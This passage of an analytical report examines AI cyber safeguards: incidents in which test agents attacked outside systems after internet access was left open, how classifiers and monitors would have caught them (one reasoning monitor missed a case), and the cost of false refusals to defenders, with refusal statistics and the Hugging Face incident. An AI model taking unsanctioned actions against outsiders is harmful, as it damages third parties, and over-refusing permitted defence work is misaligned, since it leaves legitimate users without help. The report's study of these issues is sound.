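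| Anthropic | Cyber classifiers; in the first three cases, misuse monitoring | Safety training, in the first three cases | Internet left open by mistake |

Switching off the classifiers was not enough to make the models attack outsiders. AISI's classifiers were off in all 122 runs, and the models took no unsanctioned action in 112 of them. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The choice of model evidently mattered a great deal, although Anthropic cautions that a simulation may not predict the models' behaviour on the real internet.

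The missing classifiers would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. These findings don't show that a classifier can tell an authorised attack from one that has strayed to the wrong target, because the models' assigned task was to break into a computer, which the classifiers are designed to block. The classifiers would probably have ended the exercise before the agent got near an outsider, just as OpenAI's filters stopped most of GPT-5.5's ExploitGym attempts before the agent took any action.

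Auto-review is closer to what a penetration tester needs, because it can stop individual actions while letting the work proceed. OpenAI ran it on records of the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's equivalent would have blocked two of the company's three main incidents. A separate Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning.

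The system prompt may have affected what the models tried to do. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the production system prompt and the agent program used in Codex, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI changed the prompt and the program together, so their separate effects are unknown. The result suggests that the stripped-down test set-up helped cause the behaviour, whereas the lack of a classifier only allowed it to continue.

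Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But penetration testers with access to models that refuse less often can't isolate them completely, because they have to test live systems. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards add risks of misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. It advises approved customers to specify which systems an agent may access and to monitor what it does.

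### What providers cannot see

A provider's misuse report covers only activity the provider can observe. Anthropic can read requests to Claude, but not the same attacker's requests to another company's model or to a private copy of an open-weight model. In August 2025, Anthropic said its cases probably reflected patterns across all leading models. That is plausible, but Anthropic can't confirm it from its own records.

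Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report and that they are not typical of misuse. Some selection is unavoidable, since an investigation may be unfinished or a victim may want to remain anonymous. But a company can also favour cases in which its investigators succeeded, and readers have no list of the cases it left out.

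Even a complete list of detected cases would not show how many cases there were in total. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or similar tools. Anthropic would have missed about 200 such accounts if it caught 80 per cent of them, and more than 3,300 if it caught 20 per cent. The number of bans could also rise either because misuse has increased or because detection has improved.

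A provider can easily miss accidents even in its own records. In its first search, Anthropic overlooked a set of runs with internet access, including the one behind the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. Victims may also fail to notice an intrusion. Of the three organisations in the July report, Anthropic had by then reached two, and neither had detected the intrusion.

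The accident reports at least give the number of runs examined, but their rates aren't comparable. AISI found unsanctioned action in about 1 run in 12, and Anthropic's first search found attacks on outsiders in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's agents all had internet access and faced the same kind of challenge, while Anthropic's total covers many different tests, in some of which Claude may not have had a working connection.

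Case reports also lack a comparison group. To measure how much Claude added to the Chinese-speaking group's output, an investigator would have to know what it could have produced in the same month with other tools. The reports establish that attackers obtained working exploits from hosted models, but they can't establish how many of those exploits a stricter default would have prevented, since a blocked attacker might have given up, written the code by hand or turned to another model.

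## What strict defaults cost defenders

Strict safety defaults also stop people who are trying to protect systems, which is the main argument for relaxing them. The evidence is a study of student defenders, some figures from providers and a growing number of complaints. It shows that false refusals are common in some kinds of security work, but not how many hours they waste or how many attacks they allow to spread.

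### Refusals at a defence competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 single-question conversations from the competition, using three models from 2024. Since every request came from an authorised defender, they counted every refusal as a false refusal.

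| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the others. Campbell and colleagues' percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained one of these words, and that those requests account for some 36 of the 291 refusals. About seven in eight refusals were therefore of requests with none of the words, although the researchers call this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. In a further test, the words and claims of authorisation together predicted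 refusals barely better than chance, while the meaning of the whole request predicted them well. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones, whatever words the students used.

The models refused 21.8 per cent of students' requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of permission as suspicious because attackers make them too. Removing the claims reduced refusals to 13.7 per cent. However, the researchers appear to have rewritten only the requests that had been refused, so the rate could only fall, and some of those requests might have succeeded unchanged on a second try. The study's highest refusal rate was 50 per cent, for requests with both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation, but it seems to come from only about ten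 requests. Newer models may behave differently, since Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims.

The counting method probably inflated some of the refusal rates. A program flagged an answer as a refusal if it contained any of several typical phrases, including "potentially malicious", which might well appear in a helpful answer about malware. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35 per cent, while the program flagged 50 per cent. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits. The overall rate may still be about right, because the program also missed a few refusals, and those add up when most answers are not flagged. The rates for individual tasks are less reliable.

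Some of the refusals were also defensible. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train the team. The student's purpose was legitimate, but the model couldn't verify it, and an attacker could use the same tool. Campbell and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, and several of them are security engineers who would benefit from more permissive models.

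### Blocks on ordinary engineering

By 2026 the leading models seldom refused harmless requests when run without separate safety classifiers. In tests without its production classifiers, Anthropic found that Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and Opus 5 refused 0.09 per cent. The requests covered 16 policy areas, so the results are limited evidence about security in particular, but they suggest that most false refusals on these models now come from the classifiers.

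Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also reports how often the classifiers intervened on Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 hard tasks that emphasizes science and engineering, such as simulating physics or speeding up code for graphics chips. Each model attempted every task five times.

| Model | Calls flagged | Attempts affected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
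| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | 37.5% |

A call is one request from the agent program to the model, and an attempt can involve many calls. All of Fable's flagged calls came from about a quarter of its attempts, so those attempts must have been longer than average. Once something in a long session triggers the classifier, later calls that include the same history may well trigger it again.

Flagged calls went to Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7 per cent when it ran the whole benchmark alone. The blocks may therefore have lowered Fable's score, and Opus 5's lead over Fable may be partly due to looser classifiers.

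Frontier-Bench is not a security test, so nearly all of these blocks were presumably mistakes. But the 42 per cent figure is not a false refusal rate for security requests, because Fable's classifiers also screen for dangerous biology and attempts to copy the model. Some of the tasks involve computational biology, and Anthropic does not say which classifier flagged which calls.

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected the model's classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's, which fits the benchmark figures. Much of the burden a strict default places on defenders can evidently be removed without allowing exploit generation, which Opus 5 still blocks. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's.

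Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's estimate that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involve no switch to the weaker model. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, though, so a security researcher could be blocked all day without affecting that figure much. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained at the launch that Fable refused even to read a blog post if it was "tangentially cyber related". Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. These are anecdotes, but Anthropic did not dispute the general point. One of its product heads told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be diverted.

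### Refused during an attack

Refusals harm defenders most when an attack is under way. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into its systems, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which included large numbers of real attack commands and exploit payloads. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

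Hugging Face did not name the blocked models at first, but the security company PromptArmor quotes a later technical account that identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. (PromptArmor says Opus 5, but Anthropic released that model eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, so the blocked model was probably an earlier Opus.) Anthropic lists incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart as benign uses that Fable's classifiers are not meant to block, so at least the blocks on Fable were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard. Such mistakes are understandable because a log of an attack contains the same commands as the attack.

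Hugging Face does not say in its disclosure how much time responders lost to the refusals. It does mention one benefit of the switch, that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its own systems. Some responders might prefer a private model for that reason even if the hosted ones never refused. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

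SANS, which trains security professionals, said the refusals were the part of the incident that every security chief would recognise first. Krell, a practitioner at the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media about still using Claude Opus 4.6, despite the improvements in newer models, because those models increasingly block the analysis of exploit code.

In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, uses that name for the friction that safeguards designed for the general public add to legitimate security work. Attackers avoid the penalty by choosing a model that does not refuse. Bianco argues that defenders used to have a reason to accept it, because the leading hosted models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning. Bianco proposes that security teams track how often their models refuse, and either keep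 a fallback or use a model that won't refuse at all.

The advice is sensible, but defenders get more in return than the argument implies. AISI found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on its cyber tests, so a defender using an open-weight model may face an attacker with a better one. A few months can matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, already in use by July, never completed AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in every completed run.

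Strict defaults also hinder some attackers. Anthropic and Google caught espionage groups using hosted models in 2026, though Bianco says that state-sponsored groups moved to private models after providers banned them, and some probably did. Criminals also stole keys to Claude accounts, which they would have had little reason to do if unrestricted models had served them equally well.

Hugging Face and Cisco both have a commercial interest in the question. Hugging Face's business depends on people using open models. Cisco sells security products, and Axios named it among the companies that may build OpenAI's less restricted models into their services. Hugging Face's account is still the better evidence, because it describes a specific failure that Anthropic could check against its records. Bianco draws on the same incident, so the two accounts should not count as independent confirmation.

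Strict defaults may also send legitimate users to other countries' models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported fears that restrictions on security work could drive customers from American companies to rivals in Beijing. If defenders switch to private copies of open-weight models, American providers lose revenue and can't monitor how the defenders use those models.

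### Why a provider may accept mostly mistaken blocks

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 security requests, of which 10 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the rest. On average, it blocks 9.9 malicious requests and 499.5 legitimate ones, so only about 2 per cent of its blocks are correct.

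The result depends heavily on who is asking. The table applies the same classifier to groups with different numbers of malicious requests.

| Malicious requests per 10,000 | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 450 | 69% |

Nobody outside the providers knows which row is closest to reality, and the providers can only estimate it. The proportion is probably higher for requests to write exploits than for requests to read logs, so a rule that is reasonable for exploit requests may be wasteful when applied to log requests.

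A provider may reasonably accept 500 mistaken blocks to stop 10 malicious requests. If each mistaken block wastes $100 of a defender's time, the total cost is about $50,000, or $5,000 for each malicious request stopped. A serious break-in can cost its victim far more than that, so blocking them could be worthwhile even if only a few of the 10 malicious requests would have led to one.

This calculation assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. If nine in ten get the same code from another model, the cost rises to about $50,000 for each malicious request actually prevented. Costs also vary widely around the $100 average. A programmer whose harmless request goes to a slightly weaker model loses very little, while a company under attack may lose control of more machines during the delay.

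Providers also have an incentive to be cautious. A mistaken block mostly harms defenders, but the provider takes much of the blame if its model helps with a serious attack. Anthropic learned this from the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June.

Anthropic says it accepted Fable 5's wide safety margin so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. If the realistic alternative was to keep the model from the public, even defenders may have gained, since they could use a stronger model for everything the classifiers allowed. But this justifies the wide margin only until Anthropic can build a more precise classifier. The company has already narrowed the margin for some defensive work.

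### Who gets the work back

The usual reply to these complaints is that defenders can apply for reduced-refusal access. As the table above shows, if vetting removes most malicious users, nearly every remaining block is a mistake, so a looser classifier adds little risk. However, this solution depends on the approval process, and some defenders can get approved more easily than others.

Axios reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos before there was a formal process. By the time of the report, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Organisations without the time or contacts to lobby were presumably less likely to get access, although Axios did not report how Anthropic chose.

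The tiers introduced in October are much more open, but individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover exploit development. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days. Red Team Access does cover exploit development, but Anthropic says high demand is pushing reviews past its two-week target. Red Team applicants who qualify for Defense Access can use it while they wait. OpenAI offers individuals no regular way to get reduced refusals on its newest models.

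Anthropic's programme page gives no actual waiting times, approval rates or breakdown of applicants by size. So there is no evidence of how often small applicants fail, though there is good evidence that individuals can get less than organisations.

Even after approval, customers who use Claude through a cloud company wait about five business days for the Mythos models. The separate approval for client work takes about a week for each service. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

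Small firms face additional obstacles. A good tester who has just started a company may lack the usual proofs of competence. The company may also fail to meet the alternative criteria, which require it to have been registered for a year and to have two certified testers. Anthropic's programme also excludes users on the free plan, and subscribers to Pro, the cheapest eligible plan, must buy extra credits to use Mythos. That may deter volunteers who maintain open-source software.

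The conditions on account security are justified because a stolen key may give the thief its owner's looser safeguards. In October 2026 attackers broke into an older system at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that some customers had stored keys to their AI accounts on the affected platform, and that developers found charges they had not authorised. Anthropic makes organisations with Defense Access replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer allow long-lived keys. A lone maintainer has to do this work personally, without the security staff a large company can assign to it.

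Defenders also have to apply for vetted access before they need it. The intruders at Hugging Face moved through its systems over a weekend, so even a two-day review started at the first blocked request might have finished too late. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention vetted access, and it is unclear whether approval would have allowed the log analysis. The company coped because it had the hardware and skill to run a large open-weight model itself. A small organisation with neither would have had to read the logs by hand or wait for approval.
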